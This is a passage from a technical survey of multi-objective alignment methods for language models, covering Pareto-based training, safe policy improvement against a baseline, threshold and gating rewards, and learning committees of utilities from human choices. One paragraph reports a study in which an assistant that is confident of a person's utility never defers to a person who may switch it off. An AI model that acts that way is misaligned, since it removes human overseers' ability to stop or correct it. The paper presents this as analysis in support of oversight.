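He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid separate gradients altogether. Their method, PAMA, uses advantages, which standard reinforcement learning already calculates. An answer's advantage is the amount by which its score exceeds what the algorithm expected from the policy. PAMA works as follows:

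1. The policy answers a prompt, and each reward model scores the answer.
2. The algorithm calculates an advantage for each objective and replaces any negative advantage with zero.
3. It looks for the weighted average of the advantages that is closest to zero. Since none is negative, this is simply the lowest advantage.
4. It makes the answer more likely, in proportion to that lowest advantage.

PAMA does not reinforce an answer that falls below expectations on any objective, because the answer's lowest advantage is then zero. This is close to a unanimity rule for individual answers, with the policy's usual performance as the baseline.

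A result from Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, helps to show when this is safe. They consider a small update, of size η, that raises a combined score s under a KL penalty. Such an update changes objective i by approximately

η × covariance of rᵢ and s

averaged over prompts. The covariance is positive if answers with a high s also tend to have a high rᵢ. Under PAMA, s is above zero only for answers that beat expectations on every objective. If the expectations are accurate, none of the covariances can be negative, so a small enough update should not lower any objective.

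But PAMA can stop too early. Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, with these advantages:

| Answer | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Lowest after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −2 | 0 |

PAMA reinforces none of the answers. Yet the policy is not Pareto stationary, because its average on each objective would rise from 0 to 1 if it stopped giving answer C and gave A and B half the time each.

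This conflicts with He and Maghsudi's theorem that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point. The theorem assumes smooth losses, bounded rewards and a small enough learning rate, but the problem is that its derivation leaves out the average over answers for simplicity. Pareto stationarity requires one set of weights that cancels the gradients for the whole policy. PAMA instead chooses new weights for each answer, and advantages that are never negative cannot conflict on a single answer.

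PAMA's main attraction is that it chooses weights with little computation. With n objectives and d parameters, finding the shortest average of full gradients takes a number of operations proportional to n²d, while PAMA's formula takes a number proportional to n. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, He and Maghsudi put this at about 10¹² operations against 10. These figures cover only the choice of weights, though, and any method also has to run and update the model. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained models of up to 2.6 billion parameters on four objectives and found that choosing the weights took negligible computation compared with calculating the gradients.

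He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with a version of the minimum-norm rule that also substitutes advantages for gradients:

- GPT-2 (125 million parameters) wrote film reviews that were supposed to be positive and long. PAMA scored 2.32 for sentiment, against 1.62 for the weighted sum and 1.47 for the minimum-norm version. For length, it scored 1.42, against 1.23 and 1.19.
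- GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) wrote answers that were supposed to be funny and long. PAMA raised both scores, while the weighted sum raised length but did little for humour.
- LLaMA-2 (7 billion) wrote answers that were supposed to be harmless and long. PAMA had the best harmlessness score, at 0.44 against −0.13 and −0.28, but the worst length score, at 3.14 against 5.35 and 9.08.

In the LLaMA-2 comparison, no policy beats another on both objectives, although He and Maghsudi describe PAMA as consistently better. They ran the smallest experiment with eight random seeds and each larger one with a single seed.

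PAMA did worse in an independent test. Lu and Jiang trained small models to answer mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, and two of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, failed to learn with PAMA. A likely reason for Qwen2.5-1.5B is that its answers already had the maximum conciseness score when training began. No answer could score higher than expected on conciseness, so each answer's lowest advantage would have been zero.

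### Noise, step size and optimizers

The minimum-norm guarantee applies to exact gradients and small steps. If no gradient changes by more than κ per unit of distance, a step of ηd raises every objective by at least

η|d|²(1 − κη/2)

which is positive when η is below 2/κ. Larger steps can overshoot.

The optimizer can also change the step's direction when applying it. Vári-Kakas and colleagues use Adam, which divides each entry of the step by an estimate of that entry's recent size. On the first update, Adam turns (0.1, 0.3) into a step proportional to (1, 1). The dot product of (1, 1) with g₂ = (−2, 1) is −1, so objective 2 falls.

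Noise is harder to avoid, because developers estimate each gradient from a small batch of examples. Suppose the estimate of g₁ is exact, but the estimate of g₂ is (−2, 2) half the time and (−2, 0) the other half, which averages to the true gradient, (−2, 1). The first estimate produces the step (0.31, 0.46), which lowers objective 2 at a rate of 0.15 under the true gradient. The second produces no step. The average step is therefore (0.15, 0.23), and objective 2 declines over time even though the estimates of both gradients are right on average.

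This bias arises because the weights depend on the noisy gradients. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) identified the problem in a version of the algorithm that uses batches, and *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) proposed a correction called MoCo. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, show that in the worst case the error in the direction shrinks only with the square root of the error in the gradients, so gradients a hundred times more accurate may give a direction only ten times more accurate. When the gradients are clearly distinct, the two errors shrink in proportion.

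Huang and Chen's method uses the minimum-norm rule when the gradients are distinct and fixed weights when they are not. They prove that |d|² at the best policy found so far shrinks roughly as 1/T after T steps, compared with 1/T^(1/4) for the 2019 algorithm and 1/T^(1/10) for MoCo. Ignoring constants, 10,000 steps would reduce it to about 0.0001, 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. The 1/T rate requires batches that grow in proportion to the number of steps taken. The theorem covers only how close training comes to a stationary point, so individual steps may still lower an objective.

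Lu and Jiang found that training Qwen2.5-1.5B with the minimum-norm rule reduced accuracy on test problems by 0.42 from its peak, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was the largest drop among the nine existing methods they compared. On Qwen3-1.7B, the same rule improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity together. The cause of the drop on Qwen2.5-1.5B is uncertain because Lu and Jiang did not separate the effects of noise, step size and the difference between training and test problems. They did not test GAPO.

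### Where training stops

Each step makes the new policy the baseline for the next one. With exact gradients and small steps this is harmless, because if every step improves every objective, so does the whole series. With noisy gradients, small losses on an objective can accumulate, and the algorithm never compares the current policy with the original one. A test against a fixed baseline would catch these accumulated losses.

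A stationary policy can still be a bad one. Vári-Kakas and colleagues demonstrate this with two losses to be minimized. The first is the squared distance from the point (0, 1). The second is zero on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and rises steeply on either side, so both losses are lowest at (0, 1). From a starting point inside the circle, the minimum-norm rule moved to the circle and stalled before reaching (0, 1). The second loss has a zero gradient everywhere on the circle, so putting all the weight on it makes the weighted average of the gradients zero.

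Every point on the circle is Pareto stationary for this reason. For example, the losses are 2 and 0 at (1, 0), and both are 0 at (0, 1). A unanimity committee would accept a direct move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the algorithm cannot find it because it searches only for small steps that improve both losses. *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that steps that improve only some objectives may still exist at a stationary point.

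Plain averaging of the gradients took 1,201 steps to reach (0, 1), rescaling them as GAPO does took 319, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues' own method took 265. That method calculates the weights after dividing each gradient by its loss, but applies them to the original gradients, so it loses the guarantee. If the second loss were twice the first in the earlier two-gradient example, the step would be (−0.41, 0.47), and objective 1 would get worse.

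Even when training reaches a Pareto optimal policy, which one it reaches depends on the path. Suppose objective 1 is minus the squared distance from (1, 0), and objective 2 is minus the squared distance from (−1, 0). Every point on the line between them is Pareto optimal. The minimum-norm rule goes straight to the nearest point on the line, while GAPO follows a curve:

| Start | Method | End | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
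|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | Minimum-norm | (0.5, 0) | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| (−0.5, 2) | Minimum-norm | (−0.5, 0) | −2.25 | −0.25 |
| (0.5, 2) | GAPO, p = 1 | (0.22, 0) | −0.61 | −1.49 |

At (0.5, 2) the objectives are −4.25 and −6.25, so the committee would accept a move from there to any of the three end points. Once training reaches one of them, the committee vetoes a move to either of the others. The final policy therefore depends on where training began and how it took each step, as well as on the members' objectives.

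Vári-Kakas and colleagues may have seen this in a language model. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on four objectives, their method did better on some and the rescaled minimum-norm rule did better on others. They attribute this to the two methods reaching different stationary points, but the differences were small, and they did not report checking whether either policy was stationary.

The members need not be indifferent at the point where training stops. If two objectives have gradients of (1, 0) and (−2, 0), both respond strongly to the first parameter, but in opposite directions. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 cancel these gradients, so the weighted sum of the objectives with those fixed weights is also stationary at that point. An agent with complete preferences might therefore stop in the same place.

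The point where training stops also doesn't show what the trained policy prefers. The gradients compare slightly different versions of the policy, while a preference gap concerns the options the policy chooses between. A Pareto stationary policy might choose the same option every time, even after someone improves the alternative.

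## How can a new policy be tested against a baseline on every objective?

Some methods keep the baseline fixed, rather than moving it with every step as gradient methods do, and compare each candidate policy with it separately on every objective. Their data are limited, so they also need a way to handle candidates whose quality remains uncertain.

### Multi-Objective SPIBB

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) rejects a new policy if it is judged worse than the baseline on any objective. SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, is an earlier method for a single objective. It suits fields such as medicine, where trying an untested policy could hurt someone.

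The method works offline, which means that it learns only from existing records. These show the baseline policy in use: the states (situations) it met, the actions it took, and the reward that followed on each objective. A new policy π is acceptable if

P(Jₖ(π) − Jₖ(baseline) > −ζ for every objective k) > 1 − δ

where Jₖ is a policy's expected total reward on objective k, with later rewards counting for less. The tolerance ζ (zeta) sets how large a loss the user will overlook, and δ (delta) sets the acceptable risk of a larger one. With ζ = 2 and δ = 0.1, there must be more than a 90% chance that no objective falls by two points or more.

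The user also gives each objective a weight, and the method looks for the acceptable policy with the highest weighted sum. The weights determine which of the changes allowed by the unanimity rule is made, but they cannot override a veto. Satija and colleagues point out that a limit on the weighted sum alone would have the same weakness as the mean rule.

Nobody can check the condition directly, because the true environment is unknown. The algorithm uses two stricter conditions instead:

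1. It estimates from the records where each action leads and what rewards it brings.
2. For every state x and action a, it calculates an error bound e(x, a). The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of times the action appears in the records.
3. It limits how far the new policy may move from the baseline in each state. The sum over actions of e(x, a) × |π(a|x) − baseline(a|x)| must not exceed a chosen number ε.
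4. It requires the new action probabilities to do at least as well as the baseline's on every objective, in every state, according to the estimates.
5. Among the policies that satisfy steps 3 and 4, it looks for the one with the highest weighted sum.

The baseline always satisfies steps 3 and 4, so the algorithm always has something to return.

Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no objective falls below the baseline by more than εv/(1 − γ) in any state. Here v is the largest value a policy can have, and γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. This guarantee is weak at the settings they used, so the case for the method rests on its experiments. With γ = 0.99, the permitted loss is 100εv, which is v when ε = 0.01 and 10v when ε = 0.1. No policy could lose more than 2v, so the guarantee rules out nothing when ε = 0.1.

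### Why little data leads back to the baseline

The limit in step 3 is tight when data are scarce. With 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 12.5/√n for an action that appears n times in a given state. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the new policy shifts some probability from one action to another. If the records contain 25 examples of each action, both error bounds are 2.5 and the policy can shift at most 2 percentage points of probability. With 2,500 examples of each, it can shift 20. If an action never appears, its error bound is infinite and its probability cannot change.

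This limit does not depend on rewards, so the algorithm will reject a large policy change in a rarely seen state even if the estimated gain is large on every objective.

Satija and colleagues also tested a second method, multi-objective high-confidence policy improvement (MO-HCPI), which applies an explicit statistical test. It sets aside some of the records and estimates how a candidate would have performed on them, by giving more weight to episodes in which the baseline happened to act as the candidate would. The candidate passes on an objective if

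estimated gain − t × s/√n ≥ 0

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates, n is the number of episodes, and t comes from a standard statistical table. Each objective receives an equal share of the permitted risk δ, so two objectives get 0.05 each when δ = 0.1.

Suppose a candidate has an estimated gain of 2 on each objective and s is 10. With 25 episodes, the margin for error is 3.4 and the candidate fails. With 400 episodes, the margin is 0.8 and it passes. The method tries the candidate alone, then mixed with increasing shares of the baseline, up to 90%. If every mixture fails, it returns the baseline.

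Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply a similar test to language models. Their method trains a candidate to be helpful, then scores its answers to held-out prompts with a cost model, which is a reward model for harm. If the upper confidence limit on average harm exceeds a threshold, the method returns "No Solution Found", and developers can go back to the original model. The test does not reject a candidate for being unhelpful. It also compares harm with a fixed threshold rather than with the baseline's harm, so adding a constant to every cost score could change the result, and the same threshold could be strict for one cost model and lax for another.

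A refusal due to low statistical confidence can look like a preference gap. In the example with 25 episodes, the method still refuses the candidate after sweetening raises its estimated gain from 2 to 2.5. If the candidate had been the baseline and supplied the records, the method might equally have refused to switch to the current baseline. But all the objectives may favour the candidate, in which case more data would end the refusal. The caution is also a property of the procedure that selects the policy, not of the policy.

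### Results in grid worlds and intensive care

Satija and colleagues first ran tests on 100 randomly generated 10-by-10 grids. An agent had to reach the opposite corner quickly while avoiding pits. The baselines mixed the best policy with random movement, and the records ranged from 10 to 2,000 episodes. A new policy failed if it was slower than the baseline or entered more pits.

Maximizing the weighted sum alone failed often, however much data there was. Adding step 4 without step 3 still failed often when data were scarce. With δ = 0.1, both SPIBB and MO-HCPI kept their average failure rates below 10% at every amount of data, although SPIBB failed more often when ε was 1 than when it was 0.1. With ε tuned, SPIBB improved on the baseline more than MO-HCPI did from the same data. In a smaller test with more kinds of pit, both methods became so cautious beyond 17 objectives that returning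 the baseline was the best choice. (More members can mean more vetoes even when the data are plentiful.)

The second experiment used hospital records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective was survival, and the other penalized treatments that doctors had used fewer than ten times in similar patients. The scores below are estimates from held-out records, and the experiment did not treat any patients. Higher is better for survival, and lower is better for rare treatments.

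| Policy | Survival | Rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (baseline) | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| **All weight on survival** | | |
| Weighted sum, no vetoes | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| MO-HCPI | 66.0 | 13.4 |
| **Equal weights** | | |
| Weighted sum, no vetoes | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| MO-HCPI | 86.4 | 2.6 |

With all the weight on survival, the vetoes stopped the policy from doubling its use of rare treatments, but they also kept it close to the baseline. SPIBB with equal weights improved both scores by a wide margin, so a much better policy was available, but SPIBB did not find it when the weights ignored rare treatments. Its result in the table uses ε = 0.01, and every looser setting that Satija and colleagues report broke the limit on rare treatments according to at least one of their two estimates. With equal weights, the vetoes made little difference because the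 plain weighted sum already beat the doctors on both objectives.

These runs also had no formal guarantee for SPIBB. Satija and colleagues set δ to 1, which corresponds to a confidence level of zero, and chose ε by its performance on separate validation records.

The policies differed in how aggressively they treated patients. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those states, while SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93.

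### MOPO: one objective to maximize, thresholds for the rest

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, treat the objectives unequally. Their method, MOPO, learns from pairs of answers that people have compared on several criteria. It solves the following problem:

maximize P₁(π) − τ × KL, subject to Pₖ(π) ≥ bₖ for every other objective k

Here Pₖ(π) is the probability that the policy's answer beats an answer from the source of the training data on objective k, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. If objective 1 is helpfulness and the threshold for harmlessness is 0.5, the policy should be as helpful as possible while winning at least half of its harmlessness comparisons.

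Unlike an equal veto, this method would allow harmlessness to fall from 0.8 to 0.6, since 0.6 is still above the threshold. It would also reject the starting policy itself if harmlessness started at 0.4. Helpfulness has no threshold, so it could fall below its starting level if that were necessary to meet the other objectives.

Developers rarely know what thresholds to choose, so MOPO periodically resets each one to a fixed fraction of a recent policy's level on that objective, and updates the reference policy at the same time. If the fraction is 0.9 and a policy only just meets its threshold each time, an objective could fall to 59% of its starting level after five resets. MOPO does guard against estimation error by using a pessimistic estimate of each Pₖ.

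The solution to the problem with fixed thresholds has a simple form. The new probability of an answer y is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by

exp([p₁(y) + sum over the other objectives of λₖpₖ(y)]/τ)

where pₖ(y) is the chance that y wins on objective k. The weight λₖ rises while objective k is below its threshold. Once the weights settle, this is the same policy that training on a fixed weighted sum with a KL penalty would produce. The thresholds determine the weights, but the result is still a single score, which leaves no preference gaps.

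Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on three actions. Two of them beat the third on both objectives, and each of those two beat the other on one objective. MOPO learned to choose those two equally often. Without a sweetening test, this could be either an exact tie or a gap, so one could easily mistake such a policy for an agent with a gap.

They then trained Zephyr-7b-beta, a language model, on three objectives. MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. PARM, a method in which users set the weights, scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23, so neither was better on all three. Another baseline was trained only on pairs of answers on which the objectives agreed, which in effect applies a unanimity rule to the training data. It scored 0.18, 0.09 and 0.11, below MOPO on every objective. A likely reason is that the discarded pairs contained the information about trade-offs,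 although the two methods also used different training algorithms.

### A soft gate on single answers

The methods so far compare average performance, which can hide a bad answer among many good ones. A gate instead checks each answer as the policy produces it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to train SearchLLM, a search assistant for the Chinese social media platform RedNote.

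Their reward system scores each answer from 0 to 1 on nine essential criteria, such as avoiding false claims, being consistent and following the required format. Other criteria cover qualities such as richness and brevity. The reward is

reward = gate × weighted average of the other scores

and the gate is the geometric mean of (sᵢ + 0.01)/1.01 over the nine essential scores sᵢ. A geometric mean multiplies the nine numbers and takes the ninth root. Wu and colleagues call this a soft AND, because the gate is fully open only if every essential score is 1. They add 0.01 to keep training stable when a score is close to zero.

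The gate is much softer than a veto. If an answer fails one criterion completely and gets full marks on the other eight, the gate is still about 0.6. If that answer averages 0.9 on the other qualities, it gets a reward of 0.54, more than an answer that fully meets all nine criteria but averages 0.5. Each criterion has less effect as more are added, because the gate takes a higher root. With a single criterion, a total failure would cut the reward by 99%.

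Wu and colleagues compared the gate with an ordinary weighted sum of the same scores:

| Group of criteria | Starting model | Weighted sum | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the query | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Basic quality (essential) | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Avoiding false claims (essential) | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Format (essential) | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
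| Richness | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gated model scored higher than the weighted-sum model in six of the seven groups but slightly lower in basic quality, which the gate was supposed to protect. A unanimity committee using these averages would replace the starting model with either trained model. It would not replace the weighted-sum model with the gated one, because basic quality would fall by 0.003.

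The same reward system trained and scored the models, but other evidence supports the result. In a blind comparison on 1,000 queries, human experts preferred the gated model's answers to the alternatives. In a trial with RedNote's users, the share of sessions in which people spent more than five seconds on an answer rose by 1.03%, and repeat searches fell by 2.81%. That trial compared SearchLLM with the starting model, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the gate.

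### Abstaining when judges disagree

A veto resolves disagreement in favour of the baseline, but a committee can instead abstain. The Youtu-Agent Team's *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests this approach with AI models that judge from screenshots whether an agent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, completed its task. Under strict unanimous voting, the committee records a success or a failure only if every judge reaches that verdict, and otherwise abstains. The judges' verdicts could serve as rewards in training.

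The team tested a committee of three judges (one model with two different prompts, and a second model) on 272 recorded tasks, of which 139 had succeeded according to human annotators. These are the percentages they report:

| Measure | Majority vote | Strict unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Success verdicts that were right | 81.6 | 89.8 |
| Failure verdicts that were right | 84.8 | 93.3 |
| Actual successes identified | 86.3 | 56.8 |
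| Actual failures identified | 79.7 | 63.2 |

Based on the percentages, the majority gave a verdict on all 272 tasks and was wrong on 46. The strict rule gave 178 verdicts, 15 of them wrong, and abstained on the other 94 tasks. The majority was right on 63 of those 94, so abstaining discarded about twice as many correct verdicts as incorrect ones. The team accepts this loss because developers can collect more recordings, whereas wrong rewards damage training directly.

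Judging single steps was harder. Under strict unanimity, the committee's success verdicts were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% under majority vote, but it abstained on more than half of the 346 steps.

An ordinary veto would have treated every disagreement as a failure. In the team's results for a committee of two judges, only 68.5% of the veto's failure verdicts were right, because 57 of the tasks judged failures had succeeded. Abstaining when the judges disagreed raised that share to 84.2% and left the success verdicts unchanged.

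Abstaining comes closest of these responses to leaving the options unranked, since it favours neither side. But the judges are all estimating the same thing, whether the task succeeded, so better judges would remove the disagreement.

| Method | What it compares | Who can veto | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | New policy and fixed baseline, on estimated rewards | Every objective; scarce data also block changes | Looks for another policy, or keeps the baseline |
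| MO-HCPI | New policy's lower confidence limit and the baseline's average | Every objective | Mixes in more of the baseline, then returns it |
| High-confidence safety test | Upper confidence limit on harm and a fixed threshold | The harm model only | Returns no solution |
| MOPO | Secondary objectives and moving thresholds | Secondary objectives, below their thresholds | Gives more weight to the objective that falls short |
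| Soft-AND gate | Each answer's scores and a fixed scale | Nobody | Lowers the reward |
| Strict unanimous voting | Judges' verdicts on the same task or step | Every judge can block a verdict | Abstains |

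## Can a committee be learned from human judgements?

Developers chose the members of the committees described so far, for example by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Some researchers instead try to infer the members from people's judgements. This requires data that show which options people cannot compare, which the usual training data do not record.

### What forced choices leave out

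Annotators normally see two answers and have to pick one. If an annotator can't compare them, the pick still enters the data as a preference. The same annotator may pick the other answer next time, and the reward model treats the reversal as a random mistake.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this can make a rational person look error-prone. They consider a person with two utilities, which are numbers measuring how good an option is in two different respects. When the person has to choose between x and y, they pick x if

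wΔ₁ + (1 − w)Δ₂ > 0

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's leads over y on the two utilities, and w is the weight the person gives to utility 1 on that occasion. If w varies slightly around an average of t, the chance of picking x is approximately

Φ([tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / [τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|])

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a lead into a probability, and τ is the typical variation in w. Statisticians use the same kind of formula for a person who has one utility and makes random errors, except that these "errors" are larger when the two utilities conflict.

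Suppose option a scores 2 on utility 1 and 1 on utility 2, written (2, 1), and option b scores (1, 2). With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the person picks each option half the time. If a is sweetened to a+ = (2.1, 1.1), the person still can't compare it with b, but picks it 69% of the time. A reward model fitted to these two comparisons would score a and b equally and a+ about 0.8 points higher. Because the person had to choose, the preference gap looks like a tie that sweetening breaks. If w never varied, a single utility would fit the choices perfectly, and they wouldn't reveal the gap at all.

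The proof matters for an AI assistant that can act, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. In the paper's model, deferring is never the best action if the assistant is certain of the person's utility and the person makes errors. A confident assistant that learned from forced choices would therefore not defer, even to a rational person. If people can say that options are incomparable, no other action is better on every utility than deferring to a rational person. This is weaker than showing that deferring is best, since the assistant may have no ranking of its actions.

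A simple remedy is to offer more answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes training in which an expert can prefer either option, call them equal, or call them incomparable. Even then, an expert may answer "incomparable" because the question was ambiguous or they lacked information, not because the options involve a real conflict.

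### Choice functions and hidden utilities

A choice function records which options a person keeps from any set. The person can keep several, and rejects an option only if they prefer another in the set. They don't have to say which one.

The Pareto model explains these choices with several hidden utilities. The person keeps an option unless another option in the set is better on every utility. Each utility corresponds to a committee member, and the person keeps the options that the committee would not swap for any other in the set.

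Consider a, a+ and b again:

- From a and b, the person keeps both.
- From a, a+ and b, the person keeps a+ and b.

No single utility can reproduce this if the person always keeps the highest-scoring options. As with the two identical law firm offers, a and b would have to tie, and a+ would then beat both.

The person could also have one utility but be unable to detect small differences. If a scores 0, b scores 1 and a+ scores 1.5, someone who notices only differences greater than 1 would make the same choices. We can rule this out by adding b+ = (1.1, 2.1), which completes Hare's four-item pattern. The person prefers a+ to a and b+ to b, but can't compare a with b+ or b with a+. With a single utility, a+ would score noticeably higher than a but b+ would not, so a+ would score higher than b+. The same argument starting from b puts b+ above a+, which is a contradiction.

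Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give the exact conditions under which several utilities can explain a person's choices:

- Chernoff: an option that the person keeps from a large set is also kept from any smaller set that contains it.
- Expansion: an option that the person keeps from each of two sets is also kept when the sets are combined.
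- Aizerman: removing rejected options does not lead the person to keep an option they had rejected.

Some reasonable ways of choosing fail these conditions. Suppose a person keeps only options that are best on at least one utility, and c = (1.4, 1.4) is a compromise between a and b. The person keeps c when only a or only b is the alternative, but rejects it when both are available, which violates Expansion. Under the Pareto model, the person keeps all three.

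### Learning the utilities and their number

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, proposed learning the hidden utilities with a neural network. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the network with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which starts with a broad range of smooth functions and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Their method, ChoiceGP, works as follows:

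1. It describes each option by its features, such as a laptop's speed and weight, and assigns a separate Gaussian process to each of d utilities.
2. For each pair of options that the person kept, it calculates the probability that neither beats the other on every utility.
3. For each rejected option, it calculates the probability that at least one kept option beats it on every utility.
4. It multiplies these probabilities and shifts the distribution towards utilities that make the observed choices likely.

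The probability that x beats y on every utility is the product of the terms Φ([uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)]/σ), where uᵢ is utility i and σ sets how often the person makes mistakes. With σ = 0.1, the model predicts that the person will almost certainly keep both a and b. When a+ is added, the predicted probability that the person will reject a is 71%, because a+ improves on a by only 0.1 on each utility.

ChoiceGP finds the number of utilities by starting with one and adding more until its predictions stop improving. It scores each model by estimating how well the model would predict each choice from the others, and higher scores are better. In a test with two true utilities and 50 choices from sets of three, the scores were −882 for one utility, −34 for two, −42 for three and −50 for four, so ChoiceGP correctly chose two.

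However, the large jump from one utility to two is weak evidence of preference gaps. Benavoli and colleagues assume that no two options are exactly equal, so a model with one utility gives zero probability to keeping two options. A person who is merely indifferent would therefore seem to have at least two utilities. To tell indifference from a gap, the data must include either sweetened options or a separate "equal" answer.

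Benavoli and colleagues compared ChoiceGP with the neural network on ten standard optimization problems, using sets of ten options. ChoiceGP predicted held-out choices more accurately, partly because the network often failed to find utilities that fitted even its training data. In a second simulation, a person with three utilities was shown pairs of options and either had to pick one or could keep both. ChoiceGP, which learned from the unforced choices, was more accurate than three methods that learned from forced ones. Its accuracy rose as utilities were added to the model, up to three, and then levelled off.

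They then used five datasets from engineering and soil science. Each had three measured outputs, such as the roughness, strength and elongation of a 3D-printed part, which served as the hidden utilities. The other methods needed a winner for every pair, so the researchers settled conflicts either by a majority of the three outputs or by a coin flip. The table gives each method's accuracy on held-out pairs:

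| Dataset | ChoiceGP | Best other method, majority | Best other method, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Electrical machining | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Soil | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Concrete | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle safety | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Coin flips add noise by design, so the majority column is the fairer comparison. ChoiceGP also found the correct number of utilities in all five datasets, though for electrical machining that number scored only slightly better than two utilities (−136 against −138).

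A computer generated the choices in these experiments from known utilities using the Pareto model. The results therefore show that ChoiceGP can recover a committee when one exists, but not that human choices come from one. The options in the five datasets also had only four to seven features, far fewer than a language model's answers would need.

Choices reveal only how each utility orders the options. That is enough to apply the unanimity rule to single options, but not the minimum or mean rule.

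### Keeping a reward function for each group

Conflicts can also arise between people. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) consider data from groups that disagree, with no labels showing who belongs to which group. A standard reward model merges the groups' preferences. The paper's method, POPL, instead learns a set of reward functions, so that each group should have at least one that suits it. These functions differ because the annotators disagree, whereas the members of some ensembles differ only by random seed.

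POPL treats every comparison as a separate objective, which a reward function passes if it ranks the two options as the annotator did. It chooses reward functions by lexicase selection, a method from evolutionary computing:

1. Start with a pool of random reward functions and put the comparisons in random order.
2. Remove every reward function that fails the first comparison, unless all of them fail it.
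3. Repeat with the next comparison until one reward function is left or the comparisons run out. If several are left, pick one.
4. Copy the survivor into a new pool, shuffle the comparisons, and start again with the full old pool.
5. When the new pool is full, add small random changes to its members and repeat the whole process.

If two comparisons conflict, the one that comes first in the shuffle determines which reward functions remain. Each group's comparisons come first in some shuffles, so a minority's reward function can stay in the pool.

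Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto optimal on the combined comparisons. But this holds only if the groups compared some of the same things. If one group compares only x with y and the other only z with w, a single reward function could fit every comparison and still misrepresent what the first group thinks of z and w.

In a simple simulation, two groups agreed about numbers below 0.8 but disagreed sharply about higher ones. POPL found a suitable reward function for each group, while an existing Bayesian method did so for only one. In a grid world where the groups preferred different doors, POPL learned policies that used each door, but the comparison method learned only one group's route. On simulated robot tasks where one group favoured speed and the other favoured slow, safe movement, POPL found better policies for each group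 and better compromises between them.

The last test mixed human comparisons about helpfulness with others about harmlessness, without labelling which was which. The researchers measured how often each method's scores favoured a harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt written to provoke such an answer. They also compared POPL with categorical distributional preference learning (DPL), which trains a reward model to give a range of scores for each answer.

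| Method | Jailbreak rate (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| POPL, average score | 17.6 | 66.1 |
| POPL, 10th percentile | 15.0 | 65.7 |
| Categorical DPL, default | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical DPL, cautious | 13.4 | 66.2 |

POPL did best when the methods used their default settings, but the cautious version of DPL beat both versions of POPL on both measures. A reward model trained only on harmlessness had a jailbreak rate of 3.7%, but its helpfulness accuracy was 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

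POPL learned something like a committee in this test, but then merged the members' scores. Averaging them is the mean rule, and taking their 10th percentile is a milder form of the minimum rule, so neither leaves a preference gap. Picking one reward function for each user wouldn't leave one either. Nobody has reported applying the unanimity rule to POPL's reward functions.

### How a single reward can reverse a unanimous preference

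If all annotators prefer one answer to another, a reward model trained on their comparisons will score that answer higher, provided the model can give every answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under this condition, the usual training formula ranks answers by how often annotators prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which respects unanimity.

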